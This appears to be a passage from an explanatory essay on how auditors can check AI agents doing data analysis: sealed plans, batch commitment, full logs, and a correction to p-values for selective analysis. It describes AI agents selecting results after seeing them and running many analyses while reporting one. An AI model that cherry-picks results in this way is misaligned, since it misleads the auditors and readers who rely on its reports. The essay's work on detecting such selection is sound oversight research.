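He and colleagues offer a way to explore and commit within the same study. Their software divides the data into batches. The agent locks its analysis before the first batch arrives, and the software permanently records that batch's result. The agent can then study the batch and improve its analysis for the next one. Every batch counts towards the final estimate, and the agent always chooses its analysis of a batch before seeing it. The confidence intervals were 17% to 19% narrower than when the agent had to set some batches aside for exploration. The method works for a randomised experiment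 with a fixed question, such as the company's, but it wouldn't let the agent change the question halfway through.

Fa and Culjak argue that an agent that can quickly find support for a claim can just as quickly look for analyses that would refute it, so they want every published claim to come with the best attempt to refute it. They also argue that, without new experiments, researchers should treat what agents find in existing data as hypotheses.

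### Vague plans

A plan to "adjust for relevant supplier characteristics" leaves the agent almost as free as having no plan. Committing to finished code solves most of this problem, because the code has to name each characteristic.

The company can also test a written plan for gaps. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the published method of one human team from the referee study and let them fill in whatever it left out. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the missing details mattered little. Before the company seals its plan, the auditor could have several agents follow it using the made-up losses. If their answers differ widely, the plan is too vague.

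Even a precise plan is only one of many reasonable plans. If the company worries that its result depends on arbitrary choices, it can register a set of analyses and commit to reporting all of them.

### Would a complete log be enough?

If the software records everything the agent does, the auditor can see all 256 analyses and judge the reported one in light of the others, so registration might seem unnecessary.

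Logs and code make flaws in AI-written research easier to detect. Luo and colleagues had a model look for four kinds of flaw, in sets of projects where half had the flaw. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Even then, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects and missed a third of the cases in which a system had selected results after seeing them. The researchers had planted some of the flaws themselves, and they didn't test whether a registered plan would have helped.

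| | Registered plan | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | What the agent intended to test and what would count as success | Which analyses the agent ran, in what order and with what results |
| What it can miss | Whether the agent followed the plan, and whether other plans exist | Other runs that the company never submitted, and what would have counted as success |
| What the auditor has to read | A few pages, compared with the report | Possibly hundreds of analyses, with the code and output for each |

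A log also leaves the auditor with a difficult judgement. If the agent ran 53 analyses and reported one, she has to decide whether it chose that one for its result or for a good statistical reason. With a plan, she only has to check whether the reported analysis is the planned one.

Publishing the final code leaves readers with even more work. Vaccaro argues that rerunning the code repeats only the version that worked, and that few reviewers have time to look for the versions that didn't. This is a reply to researchers who consider registration pointless when anyone can rerun an AI experiment for a dollar.

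Gunsilius and colleagues suggest a way to correct a result when there was no plan. They rerun the agent on many smaller samples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis:

Corrected p-value = reported p-value × (chance of choosing the analysis when its result looks at least this good / overall chance of choosing it)

Suppose the agent reports a p-value of 0.03. If it chooses that analysis 60% of the time when the p-value is 0.03 or lower, but 30% of the time overall, the corrected p-value is 0.03 × (60% / 30%) = 0.06. In simulations, this correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%. The method lets the agent explore freely, but it requires many reruns, and the agent has to describe its analysis accurately. It also can't correct for a manager who kept rewording the request until she liked the answer.

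For the fraud study, the auditor could start with the sealed plan, then use the log to check when the agent first opened the loss data, whether it ran the sealed code unchanged, and how many other analyses it tried. Software can make these checks without anyone reading the whole log.
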